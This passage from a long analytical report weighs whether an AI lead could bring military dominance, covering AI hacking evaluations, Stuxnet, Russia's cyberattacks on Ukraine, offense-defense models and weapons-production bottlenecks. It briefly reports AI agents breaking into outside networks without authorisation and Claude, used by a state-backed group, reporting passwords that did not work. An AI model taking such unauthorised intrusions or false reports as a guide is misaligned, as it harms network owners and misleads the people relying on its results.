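A hacker needs much less than Blackett's scientists, who could do nothing without ships, aircraft and an admiral who would listen to them. A cyber operation uses computers to get into someone else's systems, either to copy data or to stop the systems working. An AI could run one if it were capable enough and had some compute and a connection to the target's network. A frontier laboratory already has the model and the compute. Once one copy of the model can break into a system, the laboratory can start a thousand more for the cost of running them.

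A research lead may also bring hacking skill. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks this skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A cyberattack either works or fails, usually within minutes, so an AI system gets quick feedback. The shortcut Aschenbrenner describes in *Situational Awareness* includes hacking that shuts down entire armed forces.

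### What an operation yields

Most cyber operations yield intelligence. A government that reads a rival's messages may learn what the rival would concede in a negotiation or where its ships are going, and a single break-in can be enough. But the intelligence is useful only if someone can act on it, and it becomes outdated as plans change.

The effects of theft last longer, because the victim can't take back a copied file. But the thief still needs the means to use it, such as compute to run stolen model weights or a factory to build an engine from stolen drawings.

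The victim of a cyberattack starts repairs as soon as the disruption begins, so a state that disables an enemy's radar for one night gains a lasting advantage only if its aircraft fly that night. The state could instead keep its access to the enemy's systems in reserve as a threat. Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue in *The Cyber Gap* that China has built its hacking apparatus both to gain leverage in peacetime and to cause disruption in a war. But as with the other covert capabilities Pimpale discusses, proving that the threat is real helps the victim remove it.

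Slowing a rival's AI project could be more useful than other kinds of disruption, because it lengthens the lead that every other route depends on. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks cut the pace of Chinese AI progress by 40 per cent. If two laboratories would otherwise work at the same pace, the victim falls another 0.4 months behind every month, and a two-month lead grows to 2 + 6 × 0.4 = 4.4 months in six months. The attacker has to sustain the slowdown while the victim repairs its machines and cuts their outside connections.

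### How well AI systems can hack

AISI built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

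A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference between three and six. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that simulation before.

Long attacks require high reliability on each step, and small gains in that reliability greatly raise the chance of finishing. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a success rate of about 96 per cent on each step to finish 3 times in 10, since 0.963³² ≈ 0.3, and about 98 per cent to finish 6 times in 10. At the higher rate, it would finish a 100-step attack only about one time in five.

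These simulations were easier than a real attack on a well-run organisation. The model started with access to the network, which nobody was defending, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but AISI couldn't say how it would do against strong defences.

Models carry out cyber attacks better when they use more compute. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for each attempt. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which compares seven earlier models, performance rises with the logarithm of compute and shows no plateau, so each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same amount of progress. A laboratory with a lot of compute can therefore mount better attacks, but each further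 gain requires far more compute than the last.

At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a full attempt costs $1,000, so a model that succeeds 6 times in 10 costs about $1,700 per success. Twenty hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour costs $2,000, so the AI is only slightly cheaper. But an agency that wanted to run a thousand attacks at once would have to find and train a thousand experts, while a laboratory would only have to free up some chips.

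AISI also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year instead of less than threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a faster trend, partly because its test has only six tasks of eight hours or more and the new models complete nearly all of them.

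The top level on OpenAI's own scale is "Critical". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) places a model at this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at this level.

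Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI to test Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Difficulty of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

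Astra found previously unknown flaws in software including a widely used database system and a common browser. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so "Critical" shouldn't be taken to mean that Astra can break into every system. In separate tasks on evading detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and its predecessor 51. Evading detection matters for espionage, where an attacker may have to stay unnoticed for months.

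Attackers have already used less capable models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. Only a few attempts succeeded. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. The account is Anthropic's own, and some security researchers complained that it gave too little technical detail for them to verify it.

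In the summer of 2026, AI agents also broke into outside companies' networks without authorisation.

### The National Security Agency's tests

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the US government's networks, has been testing Mythos for both jobs. The New York Times described the tests in August, in an article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Current and former officials told the Times that the NSA was measuring the model's potential to break into highly protected foreign networks. Officials said the agency was looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, and testing the American military's defences. One recently departed senior official thought giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

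The officials described this use as experimental. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* relays a stronger claim from the Financial Times, that the agency was already using the model in offensive operations with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site. Neither account names a foreign network that Mythos has broken into or says what the United States gained from any break-in.

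Accounts of a test on American systems show how easily such claims become exaggerated. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, quotes an anonymous official who made a narrower claim, that the model had identified certain flaws within hours but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

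Access to the model was also uncertain. Parts of the NSA lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). A government that relies on a company's model for cyberattacks can lose it through a domestic dispute, without any action by the enemy.

### Stuxnet and what it achieved

Stuxnet is the best-known case of a cyber operation destroying industrial equipment, as a bombing raid would. Most experts believe the United States and Israel built the program to damage centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran was enriching uranium. It made the centrifuges run at harmful speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges before security researchers found it in 2010. Iran replaced the machines, and its stock of enriched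 uranium kept growing.

*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay, 2013) disputes the view of many commentators that Stuxnet proved hacking favours the attacker, helps weak states against strong ones and makes deterrence useless. It draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because the operation needed years of preparation, detailed intelligence about one plant, and experts in both centrifuges and code. Only a rich state with good spies was likely to have all of these, and the result was a modest delay to a much weaker country's programme.

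The need for secrecy also limited how much damage the attackers could do. If they had wrecked the whole plant at once, the Iranians would have known that something was wrong and looked for the cause. Doing damage slowly kept the attackers hidden for longer, but gave Iran time to replace what broke. Lindsay also thinks states find cyber operations most attractive when deterrence is working. On this view, the attackers chose Stuxnet partly because they didn't want a war, and we can learn little from it about what hacking could do for a state that did want one.

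### Russia's attacks on Ukraine

In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off electricity to roughly 230,000 people in Ukraine. Staff went to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. A second attack a year later cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour.

NotPetya, in June 2017, did far more damage. Russian military intelligence put destructive code into an update of a Ukrainian accounting program, and the code spread automatically between computers. It disabled ministries, banks and businesses across Ukraine, as well as the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and some Russian firms. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion. Maersk rebuilt most of its computer network in about ten days. Russia gained no territory and no concession from Ukraine, and Western governments imposed sanctions.

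The full invasion of February 2022 is a closer test of Aschenbrenner's claim, because Russia had an army ready to exploit any confusion. About an hour before the troops crossed the border, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network run by the American company Viasat and used by Ukraine's armed forces, among others. The attack also cut remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Microsoft counted nearly 40 destructive attacks on Ukrainian organisations by early April. Ukraine's government kept working and its army kept fighting, partly by using other communications links, and defenders stopped another attack on the power grid that April. When Russia set out to black out Ukrainian cities that autumn, it mostly used missiles and drones.

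One war isn't enough to show how much cyber operations can achieve. Russia expected to win within days and may have wanted to capture some networks intact. Ukraine had eight years of experience with Russian hackers, and foreign companies helped to defend it. Still, Russia's cyber operations caused only hours of confusion in a war that lasted years, even though Russia had capable hackers, knew its target well and chose the date of the invasion.

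### Speed, intensity and control

A hacker has to make someone else's system do harm, usually without the owner noticing. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), which draws on Russian operations against Ukraine, Lennart Maschmeyer argues that this forces a trade-off between speed, intensity (the size of the effect) and control over what happens, so that improving one tends to worsen the others.

Suppose a state wants to shut down a rival's railways next week. It can use whatever access it has now, which may stop only the ticket machines. It can release malware that spreads by itself, which may shut down the trains but also hospitals in allied countries. Or it can spend a year learning how the signals work, but the railway may change its equipment or discover the intruders in the meantime. Maschmeyer concludes that cyber operations are usually too slow, too weak or too unpredictable to have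 much strategic value.

Stuxnet had good control and was slow, with limited effects. NotPetya was intense, but its makers couldn't confine it to Ukraine.

### Which limits AI could remove

Every operation Maschmeyer and Lindsay studied relied on a small number of skilled people. Some of the limits they found might therefore come from a shortage of skilled labour, which AI could end. Others depend on the target and would remain however many copies of an AI the attacker ran.

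| Task | What more skilled labour would fix | What depends on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way in | Reading code and trying ideas | How few flaws there are, and whether any connection exists |
| Learning how the system works | Translating documents and mapping networks | Facts that nobody has written down or stored on a computer |
| Testing the attack | Building and running simulations | Whether the attacker can get the same equipment |
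| Staying hidden | Patience and fewer careless mistakes | What the victim monitors |
| Limiting the spread | Working out the likely paths | Connections that even the owner doesn't know about |
| Keeping the system down | Attacking again after each repair | Backups, spare parts and manual control |

AI would probably improve speed the most. Much of the year spent on the railway attack would go on reading, mapping and writing code, and an AI system could do that in days. But if the only way in is through an update that the railway installs every six months, the attacker may still have to wait for the next one.

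The gain in intensity is indirect. A state with ten good teams has to choose ten targets, whereas thousands of AI copies could prepare attacks on a whole country's railways, power companies and depots. Each operation might still face the trilemma, but the attacker would have many slow, careful ones ready at the same time. Maschmeyer's cases offer little evidence about this, because nobody has ever had enough skilled labour to try it.

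It is harder to predict how much AI would improve an attacker's control over a cyberattack's effects. A better analyst makes fewer mistakes about where a program will spread, but Stuxnet's builders reportedly needed to test it on real centrifuges to learn how it would behave. If an attack's effect depends on how worn a particular machine is, an AI system may be unable to find that out before it attacks.

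Running more copies of a model doesn't always improve the odds of a successful attack. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. But copies of one model have the same blind spots, so all 300 can fail for the same reason. In a real network, the first dozen failures may also alert the defenders, which could not happen in AISI's simulations because they had no defenders.

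### The defender's side

A model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the system's owner. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for flaws in its own research platform, and it found and fixed several real problems, including one that let an intruder impersonate other users. Senior NSA officials made a similar argument for keeping Mythos, which they wanted to use both to repair the Pentagon's systems and to attack others.

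Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort in. They argue that in some contests, including the search for software flaws, extra effort on both sides first favours attack and later favours defence. A simple model shows why. Suppose a program has n flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, so on average it has:

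usable flaws = n × p × (1 − p)

Suppose there are 20 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently have probability p of finding any given one. On average, the attacker has 1.8 flaws that the defender hasn't found when p is 0.1, 5 when p is 0.5, and 1.8 again when p is 0.9. The number is small at low p because the attacker finds few flaws, and at high p because the defender has found most of the same ones.

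The model assumes both sides have equally good tools, but a research lead would give one side better ones. If the leader finds 90 per cent of the 20 flaws and its rival's defenders find 50 per cent, the leader has 20 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 9 flaws to use. The advantage should shrink when the rival gets a comparable AI model, but until then the leader might have more ways into its rival's systems than any attacker has had before.

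Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. If both sides find 90 per cent of the flaws but the defender fixes only 60 per cent of those it finds in time, it removes 54 per cent of the total. The attacker then has 20 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.54), or about 8, usable flaws instead of 1.8. A phone can install an update overnight, but a power station may run the same control software for decades and be able to stop for repairs only once or twice a year. For old equipment like this, better searching could help attackers for a long time, because it exposes flaws faster than anyone can fix them.

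Restricted release is meant to give defenders a head start. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* reported that Anthropic first limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations. Anthropic later widened access to 150 organisations in 15 countries. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra in phases so that businesses could address vulnerabilities first. OpenAI kept its strongest hacking functions for a small group of trusted testers.

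The head start lasts until others have a similar model. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on AISI's short hacking tasks and seven on its simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The equivalent lag in 2025 was 6 to 10 months, according to AISI's internal tests. Four to seven months is enough time to update most office computers but not most power stations.

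A government also has to choose between defending and attacking when its rival uses the same software. If the NSA reports a flaw in a common database to its maker, the repair protects Chinese users as well as American ones. If the agency keeps the flaw secret, American hospitals and banks stay exposed to anyone else who finds it. A country that depends on computers as heavily as the United States does may have the most to lose from keeping such flaws secret.

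Some defences don't require finding flaws. An owner can disconnect a system from outside networks, keep copies of its data offline and train staff to work without the system. Isolation makes an attack slower and more dependent on spies, although Stuxnet still reached a plant that had no internet connection. Manual control costs money and reduces efficiency. The Ukrainian power workers could use it in 2015 because their grid still had hand-operated switches.

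### Disarming a state, or opening a window

To disarm a state by hacking, an attacker would have to disable nearly all its important forces at once and keep them disabled. Suppose the state could fight back with any one of 20 separate systems, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of disabling each. If the chances are independent, all 20 attacks succeed only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A flaw shared by all 20 systems would improve the odds, and so would better AI. But the attacker couldn't safely rehearse, so the 95 per cent would be only an estimate. The targets would include nuclear command systems, which states take particular care to protect.

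Keeping the systems disabled depends on whether the attacker can break in again faster than the victim can rebuild. If repairs take R days and the attacker then needs B days to get back in, the system is out of action for this share of the time:

R / (R + B)

If repairs take 10 days and the attacker then needs 300 days to prepare a new attack, the system is down 3 per cent of the time, which resembles the record so far. If AI cut the 300 days to 10, the system would be down half the time, and if it cut them to one, 91 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much faster attackers would have to prepare new attacks before hacking could hold a country down by itself. The victim would also learn from each attack. It might replace the system with something simpler or disconnect it altogether, and a new attack could then take a very long time to prepare.

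The United States has tried to disrupt its rivals through continual hacking since 2018, under a policy called "persistent engagement". Homeland Security News Wire's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* credits the policy with successes against the propaganda of the Islamic State group (ISIS), Russian election interference and criminal gangs. The article argues that it can't stop China, which can draw on military units, intelligence agencies, contractors and universities. Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, also thinks such disruption may hurt opponents but is unlikely to bring long-term stability. Both judgements are about campaigns run by people, and thousands of AI copies might match China's numbers. But to freeze a rival's technology, as Pimpale's test requires, the attacks would have to keep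 succeeding for years while the rival improved its defences.

The record supports a more limited use of hacking, in support of conventional forces. Mike Rogers, a former NSA director, described the American operation against ISIS in late 2016 as the template for combining the two, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026). An attacker with a large AI lead could probably cause wider and longer disruption than Russia did in 2022, perhaps disabling many systems for days instead of one network for hours. Hacking on that scale could decide a war if aircraft, missiles or troops were ready to move during those days. A laboratory has no such forces, so it would need a government to take advantage of the disruption, unless it only wanted to slow down another laboratory.

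## Designing new weapons, and the experiments that design needs

A hacking program is finished once it works on a computer, but when a missile design works in simulation, engineers must still build the missile, test-fire it and find the causes of any misses.

A weapons programme has six stages, which usually overlap. Theory establishes that an effect is physically possible, and design turns it into a device with specific dimensions and materials. Simulation predicts how the device will behave. Experiments supply data the simulation needs but nobody has yet, such as how quickly a new alloy wears. A prototype shows whether the parts work together. Field tests show whether a crew can use the weapon in bad weather and against an opponent trying to defeat it.

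| Stage | What more and faster researchers shorten | What they still have to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Reading, calculating and having ideas | Measurements that nobody has made yet |
| Design | Almost all of it | Test results that send them back to the drawing |
| Simulation | Writing and checking the models | Computer time, and real data to check against |
| Experiment | Choosing tests and interpreting them | Materials, equipment and the physical process itself |
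| Prototype | Drawings and instructions | Parts, machining and assembly |
| Field test | Planning and analysis | Test ranges, weather, crews and repairs |

AI might save the least time on theory, because much of it may already exist. Pimpale expects early superintelligence to develop weapons that people already foresee before any that no one has imagined, because the foreseen ones are easier. He notes that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about 30 years before anyone built one. If Pimpale is right, the first AI-designed weapons will still need most of their testing, even though most of the theory will already be done.

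### How much faster the whole programme runs

Let s be the share of a programme's time that nobody can accelerate, and k the number of times faster everything else goes. Then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose tests and other physical work take 40 per cent of a ten-year programme, and AI does the rest 50 times faster. The programme then takes 0.4 + 0.6/50 = 0.412 of its former time, or a little over four years, which makes it only about 2.4 times faster. Infinitely fast researchers would raise the speedup only to 2.5 times.

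This also shrinks the leader's advantage over a slower rival. With a k of 10, a rival working at one-fifth of the leader's research speed would finish the same programme in 4.6 years, less than six months after the leader.

Fitting a century of military progress into less than ten years, as Aschenbrenner describes, would require a more than tenfold speed-up. With k at 50, that is possible only if physical work takes up less than about 8 per cent of the original time. The 40 per cent above is only an illustration, and the true share must differ a great deal between, say, a guidance program and a submarine.

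### Why the waiting might shrink too

Optimists reply that s isn't fixed, because better researchers also need fewer tests. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale suggests that AI could automate most research and development, along with fitting systems together and preparing them for production.

In the ten-year example, physical work takes four years. If good simulations replace half the tests, two years remain. If engineers then test two prototypes at a time, one year remains. The accelerated research adds 0.12 years, so the programme takes 1.12 years, almost nine times faster than the original ten. If the researchers were infinitely fast but the physical work was unchanged, the programme would still take four years.

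Researchers can also learn more from each test. Suppose one of 64 parts is faulty and a test can show whether the fault lies in any chosen group of parts. Checking the parts one by one may take 63 tests, but testing half of the parts that could still be faulty each time takes six, because 2⁶ = 64. Real tests give less clear results, but engineers could repeat each of the six several times and still run fewer than 63.

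The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests up to 1992. It then maintained its arsenal for over 30 years without another test, partly by using computer models that its scientists could check against records of the earlier tests. A wholly new kind of weapon has no such records, so its designers can trust a simulation only as far as it rests on physics that someone has already measured.

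Parallel testing requires more prototypes, test ranges and crews, and it doesn't help when engineers must see one result before they can plan the next test. Testing whether a missile will work after ten years in storage is especially difficult. Engineers can heat its parts to age them faster, but they need evidence that heating has the same effect as years in storage.

So the optimists are right that s can fall, perhaps a long way. How far it falls depends on what is already known about the weapon and on how much test equipment its developer owns or can quickly build. A laboratory with excellent AI but no test range has the knowledge but lacks the equipment.

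### Where the Manhattan Project's money and time went

Most of the Manhattan Project's budget went on factories, though the project is the usual example of a small group of brilliant people changing the balance of power. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's total cost through 1945 at $1.89 billion in the prices of the time.

| Part of the project | Share of cost |
|---|---|
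| Oak Ridge (mainly enriching uranium) | 63% |
| Hanford (producing plutonium) | 21% |
| Special operating materials | 5% |
| Los Alamos (designing the bombs) | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Government overhead | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 1% |

Oak Ridge and Hanford together account for about 84 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost. Los Alamos and the separate research budget account for less than 8 per cent, so the project would have cost almost as much even if both had been free. The total leaves out what the Army Air Forces spent modifying 46 bombers and training crews to drop the bombs.

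The Manhattan Project saved time by using legal authority that scientific talent could not have replaced. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the government used wartime powers to take the land for the three main sites, and some residents had only 30 days to leave.

Spending is an imperfect guide to what delays a project, since a cheap calculation can hold it up longer than an expensive plant does. The schedule of the uranium bomb is better evidence. Los Alamos opened in spring 1943, and its scientists designed the bomb while others built and ran the plants that enriched the uranium. By May 1945 everything but the uranium was ready. The last of it was ready in late July, and the bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Finishing the design a year earlier would have made little difference to that date.

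The speed-up formula assumes that one stage follows another. When design and production run side by side, the finishing date depends on whichever takes longer:

total time = the larger of (design time, production time)

If production takes 27 months and design takes 24, designing 50 times faster saves nothing at all.

For the plutonium bomb, research talent was a tighter constraint. In 1944, measurements on the first reactor-made plutonium samples showed that the laboratory's original design wouldn't work, and much of the staff had to switch to a harder one. Better scientists might have finished that work sooner, but they could not have made those measurements until a reactor had produced the samples. Los Alamos trusted the uranium design enough to use it without a full test, but its scientists wanted to test-explode a plutonium device before one was used, and did so on 16 July 1945.

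The figure of 4 per cent for Los Alamos also understates the value of research, because the factories were new inventions too. Nobody knew which way of enriching uranium would work best, so the project built several plants at once. The two largest cost $512 million and $478 million. Someone who could have predicted in 1942 how well each plant would perform might have saved the Army much of that money, and perhaps some months. The optimists' best argument from the Manhattan Project is therefore that better researchers can reduce how much has to be built, as well as how long the research takes.

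Better research can reduce the industrial work needed to build a new weapon, but can't eliminate it. A superhuman physicist in 1942 would still have needed uranium ore, electricity and tens of thousands of construction workers to build an atomic bomb. Even with stolen American designs, the Soviet Union had to build its own reactors. An AI laboratory that discovered an equally powerful weapon would face a similar constraint if the weapon required a material that nobody yet produced. The discovery would be worth far more if the weapon needed only parts already on sale.

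### Fifteen years on a rail gun

The US Navy developed its rail gun without a wartime budget, and the project failed. A rail gun uses electric current instead of explosive propellant to fire a projectile at more than five times the speed of sound. The Navy began its programme in 2005, and by December 2010 a test gun in Virginia had set a record for the energy of a shot. An industry-built prototype began firing in early 2012. In 2014 the Navy announced a sea test for 2016, but it never took place.

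The Navy cancelled the programme in 2021. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* puts the cost at about $500 million over 15 years and lists the programme's problems. Intense heat quickly wore out the barrels, the gun needed so much power that it fired slowly, and ships could not spare enough electricity. Cost and competition from other weapons also contributed to the cancellation.

AI might have helped a lot with the barrels by searching for better materials and shapes, but the Navy would still have had to make each promising barrel and fire it until it wore out. The shortage of electricity was partly due to the ships. A better gun could have eased it, but otherwise the Navy might have needed new generators or new ships. The speed-up of 2.4 calculated above would have cut 15 years to a little over six, and the gun might still have failed.

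Finding out sooner that a weapon is a bad idea would also be valuable. The American Airborne Laser, a modified Boeing 747, was supposed to shoot down ballistic missiles just after launch. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, objected that a fleet of these aircraft would have to circle slowly inside enemy airspace. The programme ended in 2011. Nobody needed a flight test to see that problem, and a good AI analyst might have persuaded the Pentagon to stop funding the programme years earlier, if officials had been willing to listen.

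Both examples come from an article about excessive optimism, so they are hardly a fair sample of weapons programmes. According to the article, American weapons have still improved enormously since 1945, and people tend to expect too much of a technology in the short run and too little in the long run. That tendency is a particular problem for a forecast that depends on the next few months.

### What AI has done in laboratories so far

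AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the most impressive case of AI replacing laboratory work. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years, while AlphaFold often needs minutes. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 shapes that scientists had worked out experimentally over roughly half a century. Few areas of weapons engineering have a comparable public collection of results, although armed forces may hold useful secret records.

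Drug development shows how the stages that AI doesn't shorten limit the overall gain in speed. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, says it took about 18 months to get from choosing a biological target to a candidate drug for a lung disease, work that often takes several years. The drug still had to go through trials. In 2025 the company published results from one in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, a period that computers couldn't shorten. If developing a drug normally takes 12 years, including four to find the candidate, cutting those four years to 18 months makes the whole process only about 1.3 times faster.

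Robots can also do some of the physical work. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, an automated laboratory called A-Lab chose recipes, mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Outside chemists who re-examined the data argued that it had made no new materials, and that the mistaken claim came partly from the software's faulty analysis of the measurements. A-Lab ran around the clock, which removed one source of delay, but each sample still spent hours in a furnace, and people had to check the results.

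The closest military case is an AI pilot. In August 2020 an AI system won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot in a contest organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. AI systems first flew a real modified F-16 in December 2022, and one fought a practice dogfight against a crewed aircraft in September 2023. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The practice dogfight came three years after the simulator victory, even though the aircraft already existed.

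All of these projects began before newer models that could write those software changes much faster. The projects are therefore poor evidence of how well AI can reason about engineering in 2026, but better evidence of how long tests with furnaces, patients and aircraft take, since those tests are no faster than before.

### RAND's "wonder weapons"

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper in February 2025 on five hard problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would create for national security. The first is that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives its first owner a significant military advantage. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Senate testimony based on the paper, gives the example of a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't respond with one of its own. The other problems are broad shifts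 in power, help for non-experts who want to build weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability during the race to develop AGI.

SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), which summarizes a talk Mitre gave that June, says a wonder weapon might also be a tool that accurately predicts how complicated situations will turn out. It says no such tools existed at the time.

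Both examples are software, which is probably why "suddenly" sounds plausible. A new missile or aircraft would need prototypes and test flights, which rivals could watch for. A program can be developed and used from inside one building, though its owner still can't be sure it will work against a real enemy.

That last uncertainty would be worst for the most ambitious weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI won't make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, partly because nobody can test one under real conditions. Even a simulation that included everything its builders knew could omit decoys they didn't know about.

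Opponents also adapt once they have seen a weapon, as the Germans did with British radar. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) gives the example of drones in Ukraine, which both sides now counter with radio jamming and simple nets. A field test measures performance against the defences in use at the time, so if the enemy responds within weeks, the designers have to keep testing for as long as the war lasts.

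Governments may act on the belief that a rival is about to invent a wonder weapon, even if the weapon is imaginary. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game and finds that the prospect of such weapons makes both sides more inclined to compete.

### Weapons that need little material

Some weapons would avoid much of the delay described above. *AI and Cheap Weapons* points out that AI labour helps most where a weapon's cost lies in expertise rather than materials. Cyberweapons are the clearest case, and some biological weapons may also need far less industry than a missile or a nuclear bomb. But Mitre told the senators that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction isn't the same as building it.

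Such weapons could do terrible harm, and a small group might be able to use one. But the ability to kill people doesn't by itself give the group control over them. To make a rival obey, a weapon's owner has to threaten harm that it can carry out, limit and stop. A weapon whose effects spread unpredictably may harm the owner's own people and allies, and the owner can't call it back once the rival gives in. The victims may also retaliate with whatever they have left. Even after a successful attack, the owner would still need people to govern the territory, including police and tax collectors.

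Even armies that win by ordinary means often fail to get the government they wanted. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq, and Weisiger notes that the reason wasn't a lack of military strength. He thinks AI might make imposing a government even harder, because people who suspected that a conqueror's messages came from an AI propaganda system would be more likely to resist.

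## Building weapons and robots in quantity

The interceptors and drones in Aschenbrenner's argument matter only in large numbers, and a frontier laboratory has no production lines. Once its AI systems have designed a drone or a robot, the laboratory has to find a manufacturer or acquire the means to produce it. If that takes years, a lead of a few months may run out first.

### Getting things made without a factory

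The simplest way for a laboratory to get weapons or robots built in quantity is to order them from a carmaker or an arms company. A rich laboratory could also buy the factory. In a note to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that OpenBrain's shares have become so valuable that less than one per cent of them would pay for the factories it needs. If the company were worth $10 trillion, half of one per cent would be $50 billion, enough to buy a large carmaker.

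The new owner would then have to convert the plant. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that retooling an American car factory takes 6 to 10 months. Building a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries. In China it usually takes 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 if cost is not a constraint.

AI systems might shorten these times by directing the human workers. In the scenario, Agent-5 does this through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine it telling a worker which piece to install where while also phoning every supplier. This could prevent many delays and mistakes, but concrete would still take as long to set and novice welders would still need practice.

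Eventually robots could do the physical work too, including making more robots. Production would depend on the number of available workers until then.

### The industrial explosion

*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, describes this growth in three stages. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also discuss output that doubles every week.

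| Stage | Who does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labour | People following instructions from AI | Tenfold output within a few years |
| Robot factories | Robots directed by AI | About one doubling a year with current physical technology |
| Nanotechnology | Microscopic machines that assemble structures | Perhaps one doubling a week |

*AI 2027* also estimates that its special economic zones would take about a year to double if they were fully autonomous. The two estimates aren't independent, because the scenario's writers refer readers to earlier work by Forethought that they "basically agree with".

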